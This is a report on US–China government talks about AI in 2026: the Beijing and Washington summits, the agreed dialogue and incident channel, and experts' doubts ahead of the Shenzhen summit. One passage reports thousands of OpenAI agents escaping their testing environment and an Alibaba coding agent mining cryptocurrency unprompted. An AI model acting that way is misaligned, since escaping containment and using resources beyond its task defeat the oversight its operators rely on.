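# October 2026 doubts about a US–China AI agreement at Shenzhen, and what the November summit produced

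## Official AI talks between the United States and China before September 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 for their third summit of the year, with artificial intelligence on the agenda. In October, many experts and news outlets had considered a real agreement on AI unlikely because the two countries compete over the technology, regulate it differently and mistrust each other. Comparing those forecasts with the result shows which of the reasons held up and what we can reasonably expect from the two governments' next AI talks.

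### What a summit can produce

In summit reporting, "agreement" can mean anything from a president's remark on an aeroplane to a treaty with inspectors. The results below run from least to most binding on the two governments, each with an invented example.

| Kind of result | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Spoken understanding | One president tells reporters that both leaders want to keep AI away from terrorists. Neither government publishes anything. |
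| Promise to talk | Both governments announce that officials will meet in the spring to discuss AI risks. |
| Working channel | Each government names a duty officer who answers, day or night, when the other reports an AI-driven attack on a hospital network. |
| Joint text | The leaders issue one page, in identical wording, declaring that AI should be safe and benefit everyone. |
| Specific commitments | Both governments undertake in writing to make their companies test every new top model, before release, for its ability to help design a pathogen. |
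| Commitments with verification | Both governments give the same undertaking, and observers from each country attend a sample of the other's tests. |

Verification means any way for one side to check that the other is keeping a commitment, such as the observers in the last example. A "substantive agreement" here requires at least specific written commitments, meaning that both governments have put in writing something definite they will do or not do about AI. The results are ordered by how tightly they bind the two governments, not by how useful they are, since a hotline that somebody answers may be more useful in an emergency than a page of principles.

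### Geneva and the nuclear statement

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start official talks on the risks and benefits of AI. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) traces the official record back to that meeting. The first round of talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and no second round followed.

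The usual American explanation is that the wrong people attended. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary, describes a US team of technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) gives a similar account and adds that the Americans had come to discuss the most extreme risks from AI, while the Chinese officials wanted relief from export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.

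Accounts of the meeting differ even on its subject. MacCarthy and Schonander say it focused on military applications, Singer says extreme risks, and Fudan's researchers say technical risks and global governance. This fits Singer's view that the two sides expected to discuss different things.

Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) describes the Geneva exchange as "in-depth, professional, and constructive" and attributes the failure to hold a second round to Trump's return to office in early 2025. But the change of government cannot fully explain this, because no second round took place in the eight months Biden had left after Geneva.

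The Biden period produced one shared position. In November 2024, at the Lima summit of APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation, a forum of 21 economies), Biden and Xi both declared that people, not AI systems, must decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. As MacCarthy and Schonander point out, this was not a formal agreement, and neither government's restraint depended on the other's. Each already thought it wise, for its own reasons, to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, and officials negotiated only when and where to announce it.

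On the scale above, the nuclear statement comes close to a joint text. Both leaders endorsed the same idea, but neither took on a new obligation or offered the other a way to check. Chen (2026) notes in *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* that the statement came a few months after the working-level talks in Geneva. If those talks helped prepare it, they achieved a little more than their critics allow. The dialogue did not spread into wider military questions, although some observers at the time took the statement as a sign that it could. Trump and Xi named AI as a promising area for cooperation when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, but they started no talks.

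### DeepSeek and Mythos

Two AI models did more than the diplomats to bring the subject back.

In January 2025, the month Trump returned to office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American systems and that anyone could download. Chinese models were still close in March 2026, when the top US model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on Arena, a benchmark based on users' votes between rival answers. Fudan University researchers cite Stanford's AI Index for that figure. American officials saw a wider gap, putting DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the US leaders, according to *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, an AFP report in Hürriyet Daily News.

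These figures measure different things, and votes on chat answers probably reveal little about the skills that worry governments, such as hacking. Still, both suggest an American lead of months. If that is right, a dangerous ability that appears in an American model will soon appear in a Chinese one, and anyone may then be able to use it, because Chinese companies publish most of their models openly. So the United States can no longer deal with the problem by supervising only its own companies.

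China's position had also changed. By Fudan's figures, Chinese-made AI chips accounted for more than 41 percent of domestic shipments in 2025, so relief from export controls, China's aim in Geneva, had become somewhat less urgent. Chinese researchers had also begun to study extreme risks themselves. Singer points to tests by the Shanghai AI Lab whose results, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, resembled Anthropic's own.

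MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026 the turning point for official talks. The company said that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model to the public. It set up Project Glasswing to help selected organisations repair their systems first. The project later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access.

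Mythos affected the two governments differently. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that US officials worried about criminals or terrorists using Mythos to disrupt the financial system, and that the Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to fix weaknesses. Trump's aides were also uneasy about the models China was developing, and told reporters before the Beijing summit that the two countries needed "a channel of communication" (Al-Monitor, 2026). Chinese officials faced a foreign company that had a powerful hacking tool and would not let them examine it. Analysts told Chen in July that Mythos was among Beijing's priorities for the talks, along with how the US government would control the release of later models.

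So each government now had a reason to fear what the other's laboratories produced, which had hardly been true in Geneva. Suspicion also grew. Shortly before the Beijing summit, the White House accused actors based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation, training a cheaper model on the output of a better one. China rejected the charge.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Expectations for AI at the Beijing summit on 14 and 15 May were modest. The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, citing the Wall Street Journal, described a plan for regular meetings on three dangers: AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups using openly available models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading for the United States, and the Chinese government had so far involved Vice Finance Minister Liao Min. A US official quoted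 in Semafor's *Trump trip to China to focus on Iran, AI, and trade* spoke only of a chance to "open up a conversation".

Outside experts had similar expectations. Michael Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong told AFP that the leaders might "commit to some rhetorical signal". Analysts cited by Semafor thought Beijing was unlikely to accept significant guardrails, a word the leaders used loosely for limits or safety measures. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, offered Chen one of the more practical ideas: a no-blame hotline on which either government could report a suspected AI incident.

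Bessent gave the first account of a result on the opening day, when he told CNBC (*U.S. can hold AI talks with China*, 2026) that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". He added that the Chinese were willing to talk only because the United States was ahead. Lawder reports that in the same interview he spoke of putting "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the models and rolling them out to the world.

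Fudan University's researchers noted that the focus on non-state actors gave both governments a common enemy and let them avoid discussing their own military use of AI. They also took Bessent's remarks as the first public admission that China was a peer in the field. That reading is hard to reconcile with another remark of his they quote, that the Chinese were "substantially behind us".

Trump was vaguer, telling reporters on the flight home that he and Xi had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", according to the transcript in Senate Democrats' *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). Asked which ones, he said, "The standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." When a reporter suggested biological, nuclear and cyber risks, he replied, "Could be."

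Each government publishes a written account of a summit, called a readout, and AI appears in none of the main ones from that week. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout of the formal session, Xi proposes closer exchange on trade, health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement. AI is also absent from the ministry's readout of the leaders' second meeting, *President Xi Jinping Holds a Private Meeting* (2026), and from Foreign Minister Wang Yi's long account of the results, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026).

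The White House fact sheet of 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI either, although it sets out specific commitments on trade. According to the fact sheet, China approved the purchase of 200 Boeing aircraft and would buy at least $17 billion of American farm products a year through 2028, and the leaders created two standing boards, one for trade and one for investment.

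Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun officially confirmed the plan for talks on 19 May, in reply to a question from a journalist at the state broadcaster CCTV. He said the leaders had held "constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on May 19, 2026*, 2026). Guo spoke of developing AI as well as governing it, but did not use Bessent's word "protocol" or refer to non-state actors.

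The Beijing summit therefore produced a promise to talk. Neither government published a date, an agenda or a list of participants, or announced a hotline. The official accounts of the meetings reported no extension of the 2024 nuclear statement to other weapons, although Fudan's researchers had written beforehand that many people were watching for one. Four months later, Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders had discussed AI safety and signed nothing.

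### A summer without a meeting

Bessent said in May that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. On 21 July Chen, citing five people familiar with the plans, reported that the talks would take place in September instead. The location, the agenda and most of the participants were not yet settled, and Chinese officials expected to spend another month deciding whom to send. Neither government publicly explained the delay, so any explanation is partly guesswork, but several obstacles are apparent.

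The simplest explanation is that nobody was clearly in charge. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* makes this point about both capitals. In Washington, several bodies were competing for the lead on frontier AI (the most capable models), and a June executive order had set up only a voluntary evaluation system. In Beijing, at least eight ministries and agencies had a stake, and none had clear authority to judge the risks of a new model. Two governments that had not decided who spoke for them on AI would struggle to arrange a meeting of counterparts, and after Geneva both had reason to choose those counterparts carefully.

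The United States had assigned the AI talks to the Treasury, whose main business with China was trade. Bessent's public summary of a 30 July call with Vice Premier He Lifeng covers rare earths, farm goods and the two new boards (reproduced in TTNews, 2026). AI may have come up, but Bessent did not mention it.

American policy was also changing too fast to explain to anyone else. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive cybersecurity and biology queries. Three days later, the US government issued an export control order restricting foreign access to both models, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public entirely. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable but kept it on Mythos, the stronger model. That same month, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Fable to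 help build its K3 model, according to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026).

People who wanted the talks also disagreed about their purpose. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, hoped for agreements that would put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo wanted a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander thought both goals were too ambitious. They wanted technical experts to meet regularly, without bargaining, to compare how they test models and reduce risks. Each government would adopt whatever it found useful, whether or not the other did the same.

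They argue that trust has to be rebuilt before anyone discusses limits. The obvious weakness of this approach is that if neither side gives anything up, talks can go on for years without changing what either government does. Hawks in Washington already thought technology dialogues with China involved a lot of process and little substance. But McGuire himself judged that China had little willingness to make and keep robust safety commitments, and demanding constraints might well have meant no talks.

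Unofficial talks continued during this period. In Track Two talks, experts from two countries meet without authority to negotiate. Tsinghua University and Brookings have run one on AI since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Track 1.5 talks include both officials and people outside government. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026) describes one held in Beijing on 25 August between Chinese government agencies and American participants, including the Asia Society. Such meetings can inform official talks. One of Chen's sources said that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track Two dialogue on AI, was sounding out Chinese counterparts on American proposals.

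In early September the talks still had no settled date. Two sources told Chen on 4 September to expect them in the middle of the month, while a Treasury spokesperson said that the two sides "may meet in October". Her sources also said that Chinese officials saw the AI talks as a major deliverable of the coming Washington summit, meaning a result prepared in advance for the leaders to announce. The two sides first discussed AI within wider trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September, three days before Xi was due in Washington.

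## September 2026: forecasts before the Washington summit, and its result

The doubts people voiced in October about Shenzhen had already come up in September, when forecasters predicted that the Washington summit would produce little on AI because of competition, mistrust and different ideas of AI safety.

Hopes for a US–China agreement on AI had risen earlier. Researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused it and other AI companies of "gambling with our lives". On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown of AI development, which could hardly work without China. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, describes AI as perhaps the most widely anticipated subject of the summit.

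Neither government liked the idea of a slowdown. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and that he wanted to keep the American lead. He also dismissed fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would help China, according to the ChinaTechNews article, while Chinese state media called Amodei's proposal a ploy to hold China back.

### Sam Altman's one-page deal

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a smaller goal. He said Trump and Xi would both win the Nobel Peace Prize if they made a deal on AI. Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*, reported for Fortune on 12 September that Altman would be pleased with "some shared standards and testing". The News International's *Altman* (2026) likens the proposal to a shared checklist rather than a sweeping treaty. Altman did not think such a deal would be difficult, and compared it to "a one-page document".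 A week later, Stan listed him among the executives expected at the White House state dinner for Xi.

A page is long enough to state a principle, and the 2024 nuclear statement was only one sentence long. But that statement required nothing new of either government, whereas shared testing would require both to place obligations on their companies.

Suppose the page had said that neither country would allow the release of a model able to help design a pathogen. An American company might keep such a model on its own servers and block dangerous questions. A Chinese company might publish a similar model for anyone to download, and a user could remove the safeguards. Officials would still have to decide whether both releases broke the rule, which tests to use, who would run them, and what should happen if a model failed. They would also need a way to verify the results, or each government would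 have to take the other's word for them.

The two governments disagreed about which dangers mattered most. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) contrasts American concern about cyber vulnerabilities and loss of control with Chinese concern about regime stability and self-reliance in hardware. Both governments could have accepted an undefined promise to make AI "safe" while committing to different things.

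In the mid-2010s the United States and China made a short agreement to stop hacking each other, but it did not last well. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank in Washington, said in September that any teeth the deal once had were "pretty much gone now".

A one-page text could still be useful. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, told NPR that the best thing the governments could do was to signal "at a high level" that they must address AI safety together, along with cyber and biological risks. Officials could work out the details afterwards, and might find it easier with their leaders' backing, but that work would still be harder than agreeing on Altman's page.

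### What forecasters expected from Washington

The September forecasts sound alike in their headlines, but they ruled out different things.

Some forecasts concerned only a slowdown in AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published on 14 September, adds in the second half of its title, "Don't count them out either." In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, published in TIME on 22 September, Campbell (2026) similarly wrote that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely, but that the leaders might have an opening for narrower cooperation on its most dangerous risks.

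The bluntest forecast came from an unnamed former Trump administration official, whom Politico quoted on 23 September, the day before the leaders' talks. "There isn't a deal to be had on AI," the official said, and doubted that there ever would be. *Don't Expect an AI Deal from Trump-Xi Summit* (Goddard, 2026) reproduces the remark beside Politico's own, milder forecast that there would be no "grand bargain". The official did not define a deal, which matters because almost nobody expected a treaty, but a promise to hold a meeting was well within reach.

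In *AI Safety*, CEPA's 21 September collection of its fellows' views, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) had "little hope" of a deal. James Lewis said no one was expecting big breakthroughs, and that each side would press for concessions while making as few as possible. He thought the Americans would also want to follow up on earlier Chinese promises, none of which, in his view, had produced much. Rostoum saw little interest on either side in working together on cybersecurity, though the AI companies considered it urgent.

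Kevin Allison, another CEPA fellow, expected "at best, a working group, hotline, or framework for future talks", and no signed agreement that would be a meaningful breakthrough. Allison's reason was that the two sides define risk differently, with Beijing concerned most about protecting the Communist Party. Allison also thought that American complaints about distillation could cause tension at the summit.

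Emily Otto, also at CEPA, saw some common ground between the two governments on controlling AI. Otto argued that either government would frantically try to stop AI that began to improve itself without human direction. Otto proposed that the United States lead by example and forbid its laboratories to automate their research completely, which would not require China's consent.

#### The Economist on mutual distrust

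The fullest case for pessimism was *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), an Economist article that ChinaTechNews republished on 20 September. American officials had wanted at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi arrived. Their priority was a joint working group of officials with technical expertise and the authority to negotiate. Instead, after repeated delays, AI was one item on the agenda of Bessent's trade talks with He Lifeng.

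The magazine reported that neither side expected a breakthrough. At most, they might issue parallel statements repeating their position on nuclear weapons and naming shared worries, such as AI running out of control, bioterrorism and cyber-fraud.

Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, was "not that optimistic" about anything beyond a statement of principles. He thought the two governments might each take their own safety measures after the summit, and possibly share more information, but he considered agreement on concrete joint steps, such as the working group, unlikely. Such an agreement "might also need some accident or crisis," he added.

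Events in the two weeks before the article gave good reasons for this gloom:

- On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry defended distillation as normal in the industry and threatened to retaliate against any penalties.
- On 10 September Anthropic alleged that some Chinese laboratories had routed their users to Claude, its own model, to collect the exchanges as training data. Some of those users, it said, belonged to China's armed forces and defence companies and had entered weapons plans.
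- On 13 September Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, published an essay warning that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. He promised more international cooperation on AI, especially with poorer countries, but did not mention talks with the United States.

PBS News published *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) on 17 September. Its full headline adds, "They each see the other as the problem."

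But The Economist also reported signs of Chinese concern about losing control of AI. A Chinese internet regulator had warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI revealed that thousands of its agents had escaped from their testing environment. Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, had said that models should not continuously improve themselves without human involvement. In China, Alibaba disclosed last year that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being told to.

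Even the long-running dispute over chips looked easier to set aside. An adviser to China's government told the magazine that China might no longer need to link AI talks to export controls, because Chinese laboratories had released several impressive models since April. Stan noted on 19 September that chips the United States had already licensed for sale to China were still not reaching the country, which would have been a worse sign if China had still insisted on the link.

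Forecasters disagreed more about whether shared fears would be enough to produce an agreement than about whether the two governments had such fears. The Economist judged that shared fears would not be enough.

#### The people in the room

Seth Center, who had helped lead the American team in Geneva, told The Economist that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" does not work for something as new and fluid as AI. An official who can only repeat prepared points cannot explore an unfamiliar technical problem with a counterpart. On 22 September, *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (Summers, Acovino and Jarenwattananon, 2026) presented an NPR interview with Center about his doubts.

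The Americans also still struggled to work out which Chinese agencies to approach. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing thought China might be ready to create a Communist Party "leading group" on AI. Such groups, often led by Xi himself, make decisions across agencies. One for AI could help with authority, but officials would be just as scripted in the talks.

The unofficial Track Two talks avoid some of these problems because nobody in them has to defend a government's position. NPR reported on 18 September that experts thought Trump and Xi had only a "dim" chance of breaking the cycle of competition and mistrust, but that the unofficial talks were busy. Sacks had attended several in Shanghai and Beijing over the summer and described a sense of "shared vulnerability". Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, noticed that the Chinese participants now seemed to think AI was too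 important not to discuss, even where China was behind.

Shanahan also credited "years of quiet dialogue" in Track Two with making the 2024 nuclear statement possible. He took part in such talks, so he may overrate them. Sarah Beran, a former US diplomat, said that after China cut off military talks in 2022, American officials used Track Two meetings to float ideas for resuming them, then negotiated through official channels. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military talks in 2023.

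American officials remained wary, and some alleged that China sent spies to these meetings. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR that Track Two could gain time and do preparatory work, but could not fill a "vacuum" of leadership.

The summit's AI agenda also drew interest outside the two countries. In *트럼프-시진핑 회담의 진짜 승부처는 'AI'…'경쟁이냐 공존이냐' 시험대*, published on 22 September by the South Korean news agency Newspim, 권 (2026) described AI as the real contest of the meeting and a test of "competition or coexistence". Unusually for that week, 권 treated the outcome as an open question.

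### The announcement of the AI dialogue and incident channel

The White House published its results late on Friday 25 September, at the end of Xi's visit, in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House text's lines on AI. China's list followed on Saturday in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with AI as the seventh of eight items.

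| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
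| Incidents | Agreement to establish a "communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish a "communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two accounts match so closely that officials must have agreed on the wording. That was progress from the Beijing summit in May, when neither government's main written account of the results mentioned AI.

The small differences in timing could still matter, because "by November" would have allowed a meeting in October, which the US Treasury had suggested earlier in the month, while "in November" would not. The Korea Times took the American wording as a likely reference to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. Both governments also wrote of the "next" exchange, as though the dialogue had already begun. The Economist pointed out that no official talks devoted to AI had taken place since 2024, so the governments were probably counting the AI discussions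 in the September trade consultations.

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) had already reported in May that the leaders had decided to hold the dialogue. The Washington summit gave it a name and a month, but no list of participants, agenda or power to negotiate, so American officials still did not have the working group they had wanted.

The two governments had not previously committed to an incident channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported for Axios that Bessent had focused on it in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before, and that some people compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". But the announcement gave no date for opening the line, and it was unclear which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to tell the other. The two countries' armed forces,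 by contrast, committed to concluding a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

By the scale set out earlier, Washington produced a promise to talk and a promise to build a working channel, but no substantive agreement.

Xi had gone a little further in conversation, telling Trump on Thursday that the two sides could "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". This was close to Bessent's aim in May of keeping powerful models away from non-state groups, and it would have been easy to include in both texts, but neither government did so. They also left the 2024 position on nuclear weapons out of what they published about AI.

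#### "Super intelligence"

The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. Trump had been promoting the term because he thought "artificial" made intelligence sound "fake", and he said all US documents would use it. Berkowitz and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) both reported the White House's account.

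China's list does not support that claim. Xinhua wrote "AI" every time, including in the names of the dialogue and the channel, and recorded no agreement on terminology. Xi may have agreed politely in conversation, or the White House may have meant only that the American text would use the term.

The new name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", can mislead because the White House uses "superintelligence" to refer to all AI. Most people who work on AI use the word for a future system far more capable than any human, which is what Coxon and other critics were warning about in September. The talks could therefore cover only ordinary chatbots, and the name is not evidence that either government had agreed to discuss the more extreme danger.

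#### What Greer and Trump said about regulation

Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, reportedly played down the result. In *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, written for the specialist website Auton AI News, Mills (2026) quotes him as confirming "no specific new AI developments" from the meeting. Neither Berkowitz nor The Korea Times reports the remark, so it needs better support before anyone relies on it. If Greer did say it, he may have been speaking before the White House published its text late that night, or he may have considered a dialogue and a channel too minor to count.

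Mills also quotes Trump as saying he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", with the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. The quotation comes from the same weak source, but the position is well documented. The Economist reported that he rejected Amodei's slowdown, and Lewis and colleagues noted his complaint that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger.

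Xi, meanwhile, said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a Manila Times report that found more pomp than substance in the visit. The two leaders thus spoke quite differently in public about the risks on the same day that their officials finished a nearly identical text.

China's tone stayed warm after Xi went home. On 28 September it called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

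### Which September forecasts held

The forecasts of no slowdown and no signed agreement were right. So was Lewis's expectation of no big breakthroughs, which CBS News repeated almost unchanged in its report on the outcome. These predictions were fairly safe, because no official had publicly proposed a slowdown, and two governments that had failed all summer to arrange a meeting on AI were unlikely to sign a treaty on it.

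Allison's forecast came closest. The summit produced the outline of a hotline and a framework for future talks, and Allison had listed both among the best possible outcomes. Campbell correctly ruled out a sweeping agreement and left room for a narrower one, though the texts did not single out the most dangerous risks.

Jiang and The Economist thought a statement of principles was possible but concrete joint steps were unlikely. Instead, the governments agreed on a joint step, the incident channel, and published no principles. Jiang had given a working group with authority to negotiate as his example of an unlikely step, and none appeared.

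The reason may be that mistrust obstructs some kinds of agreement more than others. It makes a promise about testing hard to accept, because each side has to wonder whether the other will cheat. A line for reporting incidents requires much less trust, and governments that suspect each other may have more use for one. CBS News cited analysts who valued the summit's arrangements as ways to keep disputes from escalating.

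Rostoum's doubt about collaboration is harder to judge. A working incident channel would be modest cooperation on cybersecurity, but in September it was only an intention. The former official's forecast of no deal was correct if a deal requires binding limits, but too pessimistic if the channel counts as one.

On Altman's point about brevity, each government used only three sentences to record what they had agreed on the dialogue and the channel, but none of the six sentences contained a standard or a test. Forecasters looking ahead to Shenzhen in October therefore had two Trump–Xi summits from the same year as precedents, and neither had produced a written limit on AI. They could also watch whether the talks promised for November took place as planned.

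## October 2026: why experts and the press doubted a real agreement at Shenzhen

The Shenzhen summit took place eight weeks after the Washington summit. Most of October's pessimism about what Shenzhen could achieve on AI dates from 26 to 30 September, just after the Washington summit, when journalists and think tanks asked experts what that meeting had achieved and what could follow. Few of the experts mentioned Shenzhen. They were judging how far the two governments could go on AI in the near future, and the November summit was the next test of that judgement. Speakers at a public discussion on 6 October addressed the November talks directly and were more hopeful, mainly because they had more modest goals in mind.

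### Reactions to the Washington summit, 26 to 30 September

Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote that binding mutual regulations were "currently off the table". His comment appeared in *Triumph or Procrastination?* (Bresnick, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a set of short comments that the website War on the Rocks published on 30 September. Neither government wanted to slow down. Trump was pushing for faster development despite warnings from Silicon Valley, and China suspected that American talk of safety was a way to keep it in second place. Bresnick added that Beijing was optimistic about managing AI's near-term risks. The best outcome he saw was for the new dialogue to help each side understand the other's position on safety.

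Bresnick also doubted that the incident channel would help much, because China has difficulty sharing information and communicating during a crisis. Daniel Kritenbrink, the State Department's top official for East Asia under Biden, expressed similar doubts at an online briefing on 25 September. He thought an AI hotline was worth trying but would probably not work, because earlier US–China hotlines had not worked properly, according to *美전문가들 "취약한 휴전 연장…AI경쟁 본능 억제못해"* (2026), a report by the South Korean news agency Yonhap.

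In February 2023, after a US fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon off the American coast, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. By contrast, US and Soviet leaders used the hotline their countries had set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during the 1967 war in the Middle East. Hostile governments can use a hotline, but only if both are willing to answer. They might well be willing if criminals used a stolen AI model against banks in both countries, since neither government would be to blame. A call would be harder if one government suspected the other of the attack, which is also when it would matter most.

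Yonhap's other experts talked mostly about the relationship as a whole, which they saw as a truce. Thomas Christensen of Columbia University called it quite fragile and expected many problems within a year. Daniel Russel, another former head of East Asia policy at the State Department, said the real test was whether the two governments carried out their existing agreements on tariffs, farm goods, aircraft and rare earths. Edgard Kagan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies was more positive, and thought the lavish welcome for Xi showed a wish for stability that went beyond a truce. The report's headline, that the summit could not restrain the instinct to compete, sums up the mood on AI. *'전략적 안정' 재확인…AI·무역·안보는 평행선 그렸나* (2026), which Yonhap published the same day, also lists slowing AI down among the subjects on which the leaders differed.

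On 29 September, ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reported that analysts thought economic and military competition made substantial cooperation on AI unlikely any time soon. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, said that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI as a means of competing globally, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together." The analysts thought modest steps were possible and might lead to closer diplomacy later. They gave no date, but their forecast surely covered the Shenzhen summit, which was seven weeks away.

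On 30 September, the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) asked several specialists for their views on the Trump-Xi summit. In *The outcomes and potential implications of the Trump-Xi Summit 2.0* (Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues, 2026), Björn Jerdén, director of the Swedish National China Centre, saw the AI dialogue and the incident channel as progress in cooperation. But he noted that Xi had gone to Washington hoping for looser technology restrictions and that the two sides had announced no easing of export controls.

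Shannon Tiezzi, editor-in-chief of The Diplomat, wrote in the same collection that the summit had produced few deliverables, as expected. She thought the biggest practical result came from the Board of Trade, which the leaders had created in May. By late September it had a plan to lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Its counterpart, the Board of Investment, had not yet produced any results.

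Neither Jerdén nor Tiezzi made a forecast about AI, but the trade board is a rough guide to how fast these two governments work. They took four months to turn a leaders' promise into a first result on tariffs, which they had been negotiating for years and could measure in dollars. The AI dialogue had eight weeks, and neither government had published a list of participants. The leaders were also due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in the United States, so nobody had to treat Shenzhen as the last chance for an agreement.

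One article from those days, the South China Morning Post's *3 top reasons Trump will face a stronger Xi Jinping* (26 September 2026), did look ahead to Shenzhen. In it, experts expected a more confident Xi, who as host would have much more control over the agenda than he had in Washington. The article does not forecast what would happen on AI, and Xi's position could have helped or hurt the chances of an agreement. He had publicly called for keeping AI under human control, so he had a reason to put it on the agenda, but a confident host had less need to accept American terms.

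### The Brookings discussion of 6 October

The Brookings Institution held a discussion in Washington on 6 October, which the Chinese state newspaper China Daily reported on three days later in *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). James Lewis of CEPA, who has taken part in negotiations with China and had expected little from the Washington summit, was asked whether arms control was a suitable model for AI at this stage. He replied, "The short answer is no." He said that the two countries see the risks differently and that the data needed for such negotiations do not exist. He thought standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic subjects for talks.

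Matt Sheehan, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said the best near-term outcome might be "short of cooperation" but better than unbridled competition. He hoped the November talks would become a regular, structured dialogue and give the two sides a way to communicate about fast-moving AI incidents that cross borders. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, shared both hopes and thought they were feasible. He thought official talks mattered even if they began small, because Chinese participants need approval from the top before they can engage.

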